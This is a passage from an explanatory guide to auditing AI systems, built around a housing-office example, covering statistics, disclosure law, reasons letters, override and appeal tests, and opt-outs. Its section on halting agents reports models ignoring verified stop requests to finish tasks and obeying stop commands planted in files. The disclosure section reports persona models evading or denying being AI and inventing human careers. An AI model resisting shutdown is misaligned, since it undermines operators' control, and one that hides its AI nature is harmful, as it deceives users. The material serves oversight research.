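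These calculations assume that every application is a separate piece of evidence. To save time, the auditor might write 77 templates for each group and reword each one five times, which also makes 385. But five versions of the same story will tend to get the same answer. If m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template, her effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 385 / [1 + 4 × 0.5] ≈ 128

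Her 385 applications give her only about as much information as 128 independent ones, so her chance of detecting the gap falls from 80% to about 37%. Writing more templates would help her more than rewording the ones she has. Vohra and Ravikiran made over 40,000 requests but used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply to other applications.

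### When every test succeeds

Suppose the auditor submits 300 varied applications to check whether the system reads the eviction date correctly, and it makes no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If the system misreads a share p of applications, the chance of no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests, the upper limit is 3 / 300, or 1%. The system could misread the eviction dates of about 100 of the office's 10,000 yearly applicants and still have a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. To bring the limit down to ten people, she would need 3,000 tests without an error.

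She should therefore report "no errors in 300 tests, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1%". If the 300 applications were rewordings of a few templates, the limit would be higher.

### Many comparisons, random outputs and new versions

An auditor who runs enough tests will get a false alarm by chance. With 14 independent tests of fair systems, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, so their corrected limit was 0.36%. Two of the nine models that had seemed to favour Black names did not meet it.

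The Bonferroni correction makes real differences harder to detect when an auditor runs many tests. Vohra and Ravikiran instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings an auditor reports. Either method requires her to count every comparison she made, including those she leaves out of the report.

Another problem is that language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application may get different answers. Auditors usually reduce this randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls it, to zero. Gao and colleagues treat the answers at that setting as fixed, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some variation can remain.

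In a paired test, random variation in the system's answers can look like discrimination. Suppose a borderline application passes the cut-off nine times out of ten, regardless of how well its English is written. The chance that the fluent copy passes and the clumsy one doesn't is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, which is above the auditor's 5% threshold. She could detect this with her control pairs, because identical copies would get different results just as often. The claim that the same facts get the same treatment would still be false, but to fix the problem the office would need to make the scores more consistent. Retraining the model on clumsy English wouldn't help.

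Results also go out of date. In under three years, OpenAI's models went from favouring White names to favouring Black names, and then to showing no clear gap. On TikTok, earlier research found that following a creator affected recommendations most. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated the work more than three years later, watching videos for longer had the strongest effect, although the missing records of follows may explain part of the difference. The housing auditor should therefore rerun the same pairs whenever a component changes.

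### What averages hide

A small average gap can conceal many individual differences. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Only the White-named candidate got a callback in roughly 1,460 of these pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in roughly 2,180. Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of three percentage points. Some may be due to randomness, but a callback for one candidate does not help another who loses an interview.

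The effect can also be opposite for different groups. Morosini and colleagues found that changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had little average effect on what X showed it. But when they looked at each persona separately, about twice as many effects were significant as chance would predict, some positive and others negative. This is good evidence that the effects vary between personas. Perhaps half of the significant results were false alarms, however, so the evidence about any one persona is weaker.

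In the Uber audit, checking only the average would have missed a change in how the company divided fares. Uber's mean share stayed at 25% after it introduced dynamic pricing, as the company had claimed, but its median share rose to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. The mean didn't change because on other trips Uber paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to take a larger share of higher fares, so the amount it kept per hour that drivers spent on trips, before its other costs, was 38% higher than from 2020 to early 2022. Of 114 drivers with records covering the year before and the year after dynamic pricing began, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more.

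The housing auditor should therefore look at the split pairs in both directions and at the groups she named in advance. Clumsy English might hurt applicants who describe violence, because the language model misses a hint, but help applicants whose short sentences state an eviction date clearly. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero.

### Invented cases and real people

Even a large, well-matched test shows only how the system treats the cases the auditor submitted. Invented applications tend to be complete and tidy, while real applicants may leave out the most important fact, contradict themselves or attach a photograph of a letter. Names are also a weak stand-in for identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that models make racist decisions from dialect alone. A test that changes only the name would miss this.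 Some models can recognise a set of near-identical applications as a test.

The results also depend on which cases the auditor tests. The housing auditor chose applications near the cut-off because small differences are most likely to change the decision there. If 10% of her pairs split, she can't conclude that 10% of real applicants are affected, since most of them are far from the cut-off.

The auditor can get a more realistic estimate by starting from real applications. With the office's permission and the names removed, she draws a random sample of past applications written in clumsy English. A caseworker rewrites each one fluently without adding or removing any facts, and the auditor submits both versions to a test copy of the system. The share of pairs in which only the fluent version clears estimates how often real applicants who write in clumsy English fail to clear because of their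 wording. It still leaves out anyone who gave up on the form.

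## Transparency tests: notice, disclosure and reasons

None of the five claims in the housing auditor's register covers what the office tells applicants about the system. A family could wait three weeks without knowing that software had ranked their application, or get a letter whose reason had little to do with the result. She therefore adds three claims to the register and dates them before she tests anything:

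1. Applicants learn that software will rank them before they submit the form.
2. If the office uses a chatbot, it discloses that it is an AI when someone asks.
3. When the office gives an applicant a reason, it is specific and matches what drove the decision.

These tests measure what an applicant can find out about her own case, unlike the transparency scores covered under "Auditing the documents", which measure what companies publish about their models.

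### Notice

A notice is only useful while the applicant can still act on it. If she knows that a language model will read her form, she can write the date of her eviction instead of "a week Friday", or ask for a human to read it. After she submits the form, she can no longer change her wording and may not be able to ask for a human.

The auditor tests this by applying. She fills in the form on a phone and on a computer, in every language the office offers. She takes a screenshot of every screen and marks the first one that mentions AI without her having to open a link. She also visits a night shelter, because people who get help with the form there may never look at the screen.

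In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires the information to be "clear and distinguishable" and given no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left this duty in place. Only the duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form has a grace period, which lasts until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

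But Article 50 would not require the housing office to tell anyone about the ranking. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* limits the duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange and excludes those that work only in the background. The office's web form collects facts and does not reply. The postponed high-risk rules may fill this gap, since they cover access to essential services, according to Mondaq's *Yes, August 2 Still Matters*.

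A new Colorado law, SB 26-189, fits the housing case better. It covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, and Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* lists housing among the areas the law covers. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, an organisation must give clear and conspicuous notice before such a tool influences a decision. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

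### Disclosure

Suppose the office adds a chatbot to help people fill in the form, and its instructions begin "You are Sam, a housing adviser with 15 years' experience." Article 50 does apply to this chatbot. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS summarises the Commission's guidance and notes that such a system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks.

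California has had a narrower duty since 1 January 2026. Under SB 243, the operator of a companion chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise believe they are talking to a human. The law covers chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user and excludes customer service, according to Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*, so it would probably not apply to Sam. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with companion chatbot laws, three of which are already in force, in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

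The auditor asks Sam plainly ("Am I talking to a real person?") and indirectly ("How long have you worked here?"). If the developer can provide a copy without the housing-adviser role, she asks it the same questions to see what difference the role makes. She sorts the replies by whether they disclose that the speaker is an AI, dodge the question or claim to be human. Dodging a plain question is a failure. The right standard for indirect questions is less obvious, but at a minimum Sam shouldn't invent a human career.

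The largest study of such questions is *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute. The study first surveyed 503 UK adults, 62.6% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. It then gave 784 people from 49 countries scenarios of this kind and collected 3,152 responses, typed or spoken, in five languages. Participants asked directly in only 31% of the responses. In another 18% they asked something personal, such as "Are you married?", and in 11% they set a task or asked for something like a video call. In 37% they made no clear attempt to find out.

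The researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions while each played a role, such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AIs in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. These rates count evasive answers as failures to disclose, so a model that scored 8% did not necessarily claim to be human the rest of the time. Rates could differ greatly between models from the same company, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which disclosed in 13% of cases, and its GPT-5.1, which disclosed in 86%.

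Among text models, the wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation and the choice of model for 18%. An auditor who asks "Are you an AI?" 300 times therefore learns less than one who asks in 300 different ways. Auditors can take questions from the study's public data, which include 573 direct questions that people typed.

The developer's instructions can matter even more. The researchers tested the three best models of each type with different instructions. The models disclosed that they were AI 75% to 91% of the time when given no role, and 52% to 78% of the time when given one. Adding "Never say you are AI" lowered the rate to between 3% and 27%. As with the hiring models, the housing auditor has to test Sam with the office's own instructions, and she should ask to read them.

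Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open-weight models four indirect questions, such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" When the models had no role, or the role of an AI assistant, over 99% of their replies acknowledged that they were AIs. When he cast them as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a musician or a small business owner, the share fell to 36.2%. In one conversation, a model in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

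Diep then tried to raise the rate for the neurosurgeon by changing a few words of the instructions.

| Change to the neurosurgeon's instructions | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The last line is easy to add, so the auditor could recommend it for Sam. But she would need to test Sam again afterwards, because the effect ranged from a fall of 8 points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another. Diep used only one wording for each role. His percentages aren't comparable with those in *RealityTest*, because he also counted indirect acknowledgements, such as a denial of human experience.

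### Do people understand the notice?

Neither study measured what users believed after reading the replies. A notice can likewise leave people with a false belief even if it appears on time and in large type.

According to AKOS, the Commission's guidance rules out notices such as those buried in the terms of use, "I am a digital assistant", and "This system uses an LLM" (a large language model). A regulator can check a notice against that list by reading it, but has to ask applicants to find out whether they understand it. Even a warning that people understand may not change how much they trust a system. Diep cites an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which telling people beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not reduce their trust in a chatbot.

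The score alone determines an applicant's place in the housing queue unless someone steps in. Suppose the form opens with "We use AI to support the prioritisation of applications." This statement is true, prominent and early, but an applicant might reasonably take it to mean that a person decides with some help from a computer.

To test the notice, the auditor asks 50 people like the office's applicants, including some with little English, to fill in the form and then asks them, "Who or what decides how soon you get help?" She might set the pass mark at 80% correct. Because many people may guess that a computer is involved, another 50 fill in a copy without the notice and answer the same question. If 60% of the first group and 56% of the second answer correctly, the notice fails, and there is little sign that people learned anything from it. She could then try the wording "A computer program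 will score your application, and your score decides how soon you get help."

### Reasons

Suppose the office now writes to everyone who misses the cut-off, and many of the letters give the reason "income too high". The auditor first checks whether the reason is specific enough for an applicant to see which fact counted against her and what would have led to a different result. "You did not meet our priority criteria" gives her neither piece of information. "Income too high" identifies the fact, but it would be better to state the income limit as well.

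Colorado's law will require something like this. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organisation must describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role in it. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes a definition of "adverse outcome" that includes decisions materially reducing someone's access to a service. Lawyers may disagree about whether a longer wait for a caseworker qualifies.

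The auditor then uses a counterfactual check to test whether the stated reason is true. She changes the fact it cites, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the decision changes. She draws 40 files at random from applicants whose letters gave "income too high" and copies them into the test system. In each copy she lowers the income to a level typical of applicants who cleared the cut-off, and corrects any mention of income in the free text because the language model reads that too. She resubmits the originals unchanged, and all 40 miss the cut-off again. Of the 40 copies with a lower income, 6 clear it.

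Income made the difference for those 6 applicants. The other 34 would have missed the cut-off even with an income at that level, so any of them who cut their working hours because of the letter would have lost wages without qualifying. With only 40 files, the true share of such letters in which income makes the difference could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

But the result doesn't show that income had no influence on the other 34, because income may have affected the outcome in combination with other factors. Suppose the cut-off is 60 points and an applicant scores 50. A lower income would add 7 points and a recorded shelter stay would add 6. Neither change alone would bring the score up to the cut-off, but both together would raise it to 63. The auditor can look for such cases by changing the factors separately and then together. The auditor tries a shelter stay because earlier tests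 suggested that it matters.

| Change to the 40 files | Files that clear the cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Lower income | 6 |
| Add a recorded shelter stay | 21 |
| Both | 34 |

At most 27 files (6 + 21) could have cleared with a single change, so at least 7 needed both. Changing the stay altered far more decisions than changing income did, but the letters never mentioned the stay.

Income could also be a sufficient reason for rejection without being the only one. If the office automatically turned down anyone above an income limit, and separately anyone without a shelter record, lowering an applicant's income would not help if the applicant also lacked a shelter record. A letter citing only income would be true but incomplete. To test for this, the auditor takes files that cleared the cut-off and raises the income to the level in the rejected files. If most still clear it, an income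 at that level is not enough to keep people out, and she can report that the letters are misleading. She still can't tell whether someone at the office chose the reason to deceive people or the software filled in a badly written template.

### Reasons that one person cannot check

An applicant has only her own letter, so she can't do any of this. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that a person can't detect a false reason from a single explanation given by a remote system. They compare the system to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's their shoes. Each person can check that he is wearing those shoes and that he didn't get in, but not whether the shoes were the reason.

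In their proof, a system C makes a yes-or-no decision about a person x, using some facts that the provider is willing to admit to, x_l, and others that it wants to hide, x_d. The provider first computes the real decision, y = C(x). It then makes up a second rule, C′, that uses only the admissible facts and gives the same answer for this person:

C′(x_l) = y

The provider explains C′ and sends that explanation with the real decision. A rule like C′ is easy to find, because half of all possible rules based on the admissible facts match the real decision for any one person.

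In the housing case, suppose a woman misses the cut-off because she has no shelter record. She earns $1,900 a month, so the office writes that her income is over a limit of $1,800, a reason consistent with everything she can check.

The office can make up a different rule for each applicant, but two applicants who compare letters may find that no single rule fits both. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they have the same admissible facts but get different decisions:

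x_l¹ = x_l² and C(x¹) ≠ C(x²)

If another applicant earns $1,900 and matches the woman on every other admissible fact but clears the cut-off, the office must be using something it hasn't disclosed. Le Merrer and Trédan proved that every system that relies on hidden facts has at least one such pair of cases.

Finding a pair can take many tests, however. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers, and treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status as the hidden facts. Replacing all four in a customer's file with another customer's changed the credit decision 4.25% of the time, while replacing only sex and marital status changed it 0.27% of the time. They estimated that a user would have to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of catching the deception. The calculation behind the rule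 of three gives lower figures from the same average rates, about 106 and 1,700, but those are also far too many for one applicant.

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool what they observe. This helps because the number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the number of people. A tenants' union with 200 letters can compare 19,900 pairs. Few pairs will match on every admissible fact, but the union doesn't need an exact match if the letters state a firm limit. If that limit is $1,800, one applicant who earned $2,100 and still cleared the cut-off is enough to contradict it.

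If the letters say only that income "was taken into account", the union can't contradict them this way. It would need two applicants who match on everything the office admits to using, and the office may not publish that list. The proof also works only if identical applications always get identical decisions. As in the paired tests, random variation could give a matching pair different decisions, so the auditor should resubmit both files several times before accusing anyone. Even if the union finds no contradiction, the office may still be hiding its real reason.

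## Override tests: can people stop or correct the system?

An applicant who discovers that the software ranked her wrongly still needs someone who can change the result. A person overrides a system by stopping, changing or reversing what it does or recommends. In the housing office, a caseworker can reject the ranking, an applicant can appeal it, and whoever operates the software can switch it off. The office may provide one of these powers and neglect another, so the auditor tests each one.

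| Power | Does the control exist? | Do people use it? | Does it take effect? | Does anyone pay for using it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker rejects the ranking | Can she move an application from her own screen? | How many planted errors does she correct? | Does the queue change within a day? | Do managers mark her down? |
| An applicant gets her place changed | Does the letter explain how to appeal? | What share of those below the cut-off appeal? | Does winning move her up? | Does she lose her place while she waits? |
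| An operator halts the software | Who can do it at night? | Has anyone tried it, even in a drill? | Does every automated action stop? | Does the operator get blamed for the backlog? |

The fourth claim in the register requires caseworkers to correct at least 80% of planted errors. The auditor adds and dates two more claims: that at least 90% of wrongly ranked test applicants who appeal move up within three days, and that the operator can stop every automated action within ten minutes.

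### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The office's logs show that caseworkers changed 3% of rankings last year, or 300 out of 10,000. If the system ranked 3% of applications wrongly, caseworkers may have corrected every error, or they may have changed correct rankings and left errors in place. If it ranked 20% wrongly, they missed at least 1,700 of the 2,000 errors.

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. A manager who saw only the 45% override rate might have concluded that they were reviewing the advice carefully.

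*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI that writes and tests software, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is only rubber-stamping its work. The comparison can reveal this, but matching rates don't prove that people are overriding the right cases. To check that, the auditor needs cases where she already knows the answer.

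### Planting errors

The housing auditor runs the test as follows:

1. She writes 60 applications that experienced caseworkers from another city, who see no scores, all place in the most urgent fifth. The developer gives each one a false score below the cut-off.
2. She writes another 60 that the same caseworkers agree are less urgent, and these get accurate low scores. They show whether staff correct errors or just move a lot of people up.
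3. She feeds all 120 into the staff queue over six weeks, among about 1,150 real applications. If half of what staff saw was wrong, they would soon notice.
4. She records what staff do and whether the queue changes, then removes each test case before it can take a caseworker's time from a real family.

She tells staff beforehand that the office will run such tests and that nobody will be disciplined over the results. The warning may make staff more careful than usual, in which case the results would make the office look better than it normally is.

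Suppose the staff correct 21 of the 60 errors, or 35%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 48%, so even the upper end is far below the 80% threshold and the claim fails. The staff move up only 3 of the 60 accurately ranked cases, so they have some ability to tell errors from accurate rankings.

The total combines two types of error, which staff corrected at very different rates. In 20 of the applications, the false score came with an obvious mistake on the screen, such as an eviction date in the wrong year, and staff corrected 15 of them. In the other 40, the score ignored the fact that a full shelter had turned the family away, which is the fault the auditor found when she tested the system's objective. Staff corrected only 6 of those.

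Of the 21 applications that staff moved up, the software puts 4 back when it recalculates the scores overnight. That leaves 17 lasting corrections out of 60, or 28%. This rate applies only to applications that staff open. If they open half, the office corrects about 14% of such errors overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar end-to-end measure for companies that rely partly on AI systems to monitor their AI agents. The measure counts the deliberately planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.

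To find out why staff miss so much, the auditor gives the same 60 applications to other caseworkers in the office, with the same time per file but no scores. Suppose they identify 50 as urgent. Then the staff have the skill and information they need, and seeing the score is making their judgement worse. One remedy in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation.

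### Why reviewers accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in how to use and criticise AI. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, while the other half could consult a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

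The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial was small and used fictitious cases, and a tool that is wrong half the time is less accurate than most that a hospital would buy.

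Experience helps people reject wrong AI suggestions, though perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

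Other studies find a much weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate from a tissue sample before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a mistake after right advice in 29. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the mammogram figures, because the advice was sound in many of the 560 assessments. Committing to an estimate first may also have protected the pathologists. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

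*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing something close to their real job, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. The radiologists don't fit this explanation, since they were experts reading mammograms. An auditor can't predict from these studies how the housing staff will behave, so there is good reason to test them.

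The effort it takes to override a system probably also affects whether people do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra effort. The auditor therefore counts the steps needed to accept the system's output and the steps needed to change it. If accepting a score takes one click but changing it takes a form, a written reason and a manager's signature, the office has made it hard to override the system.

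Staff may also have reason to fear the consequences of overriding the system. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished for Overriding AI Decisions* reports on experiments by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, who found that people often penalised workers for disregarding an AI's recommendation, even when the worker's own decision led to a better result. The housing auditor can check for this by testing managers with two versions of a case in which a family came to harm. In one the caseworker followed the score, and in the other she overrode it for reasons that were sensible at the time. If managers blame the second caseworker more, her colleagues have probably learned not to override the scores.

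### Appeals and what a reversal rate means

Applicants can catch errors that caseworkers miss, because they know their own circumstances. But few people appeal, even when the odds seem good. The best figures on appeals come from US health insurance, where many private insurers require a doctor to get approval before giving a treatment, and some now use AI to review the requests.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people on Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. The insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) used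 different data on the largest insurers' non-urgent requests in 2025 and found that 67% of appeals succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene.

The high success rate of appeals doesn't show that most refusals were wrong. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that a first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the insurer was right to refuse it at the time. People with strong cases are also presumably more likely to appeal. Successful appeals made up about 9% of all refusals in 2024 (11.5% × 80.7%), and nobody knows how many of the remaining refusals would have been overturned on appeal. The figures also don't separate refusals that involved AI from those that didn't.

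An auditor with access to the files can estimate how many people were ranked too low but never appealed. Suppose 8,000 housing applicants miss the cut-off in a year, 80 of them appeal, and 48 win. The 60% success rate describes only the 80 who appealed. The auditor draws 200 files at random from the other 7,920 and sends them to the staff who decide appeals. If the staff would move 30 of the 200 (15%) above the cut-off, then about 1,200 people who never appealed were probably ranked too low. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be anywhere from about 850 to 1,630.

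She also tests the appeal route. Twenty test applicants, each with a deliberately wrong score, appeal by phone, by letter and online. Staff agree with 16, but only 12 move up the queue within three days, because letters wait for a manager who works only on Thursdays. That is 60%, below the 90% threshold. If the office published just the share of appeals it upheld, 80% in this test, readers would not see the delay.

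### Halting a running system

A model that scores applications runs only when it has one to score, so switching it off mostly requires another way to rank applicants. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as sending messages or editing files with little supervision, is harder to stop. By the time someone notices a mistake, the agent may have repeated it hundreds of times.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers didn't test the agents, so a product with no documented stop option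 may still have one, and a documented option may not work.

People can also tell some agents to stop by sending an ordinary message, and then whether the agent stops depends on the model. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then recorded what seven recent models did next. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on which of three sets of tasks was used. The highest rate for any one model on any set was 11.7%, while four of the seven models stayed at about 1% or below on all three sets.

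In a smaller run without the signature check, failures were generally more common, and one model's failure rate reached 47.5% on one set of tasks. In about three-quarters of the failures, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An auditor who searches the transcripts for refusals would miss most of the failures, so she has to look at the agent's actions.

The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the agents read during their work. An agent should ignore such a request, since anyone could have written it. One model stopped in 26 of 32 cases and another in none. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one, so a stop test needs both kinds of request.

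People disagree about what such failures mean. Theorists such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that a capable agent may resist being switched off because it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off. Some results fit that account. Models sometimes carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. Other results suggest confusion. On one set of tasks, the most common stated reason was that the request looked suspicious. On another, 18.5% of the failures came from models that agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motivation, and many failures came with no stated reason.

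The auditor can judge a stop control without settling this dispute. She needs to know whether it works by instructing the model to stop or by cutting off the model's ability to act, for instance by ending the program and cancelling its passwords. The second kind doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, though it can fail in other ways.

Suppose the housing office adds an agent that closes applications when people don't reply to messages. The auditor arranges a drill on a test copy, without telling the night operator when it will happen. The operator finds the stop button in two minutes, and the agent makes no new decisions. But 40 closures were already waiting in another program, and they go through over the next two hours. The ten-minute claim fails, and the developer has to connect the stop button to that program too.

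Being able to stop a system quickly is of little use if nobody knows there is a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. If an alert takes two days to reach a person and the fix takes ten minutes, the office should work on getting alerts to people sooner.

### Article 14 and the case against human oversight

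Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Like the other high-risk rules, this duty will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

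Article 14 covers the reviewer and the operator, but it doesn't give the affected person an appeal. It also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An office could give its staff an override button and train them to use it, and they might still miss two-thirds of the errors.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and identified two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, because of this, the policies legitimise faulty systems. An agency can adopt a bad algorithm because a person has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

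Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it justify in writing why it should use one at all, with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms outright or to hand decisions over to them.

The evidence on the first flaw Green describes is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The software miscalculated some of the scores, but the workers could override them, which reduced the effect of the errors. The workers had the advantage of still being able to see the correct case history in another part of the system.

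That advantage may explain much of the difference between the studies. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks how doctors who are right 80% of the time could tell when a system that is right 90% of the time has made a mistake. If they have only the same information as the system, they will probably struggle. A reviewer who has information that the system lacks, or who can phone the applicant, has a better chance.

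Another reply, made in The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, is to accept that oversight often fails and have the law require proof that it works. Green asks agencies for something similar, and a planted-error test is one way to supply the evidence. But such a test answers only his first objection. Even if the housing staff learned to correct 95% of planted errors, the software would still rank families by what they cost the city in shelter bills, and the office would still have to justify using it.

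## Opt-out tests: does refusal work, and what does it cost?

An applicant can appeal a decision the housing office has already made, or she can opt out in advance. Opting out might mean asking for a person to decide instead of an AI, turning off personalisation (the use of her past behaviour to choose what she sees), or refusing to let a developer train models on her data. The auditor tests each refusal separately, because someone who turns off personalised videos may still be supplying training data.

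The same procedure works for all of them:

1. Find the choice. The auditor starts where an ordinary user would, and notes whether the choice exists, who sets it and what the default is.
2. Count the steps. She compares the clicks, forms and identity checks needed to refuse with those needed to accept.
3. Refuse, from accounts or applications that she controls, and save any confirmation.
4. Compare the results with those of matched accounts that did not refuse, at the same time. Otherwise she can't separate the effect of refusing from an ordinary change in the system.
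5. Check again the next day, after a month and after each update, to see whether the refusal lasts.

Many refusals fail at the third step. *PrivAudit* (2026) cites earlier research that went through the whole opt-out process on 330 websites and found that nearly 30% of requests failed.

Before starting, the auditor should also write down what the refusal is supposed to achieve, because the best-known experiment of this kind led to a dispute over that question.

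### Mozilla's YouTube experiment

Between December 2021 and June 2022, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022, *Does This Button Work?*). Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos, and 22,722 of them provided data for the analysis.

The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different feedback signal: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the control group, the button looked the same but sent nothing, which Mozilla compares to a placebo in a medical trial. The sixth group had no extra button. Because people in the control group had also rejected videos, their recommendations showed what YouTube suggests to such people when it receives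 no signal.

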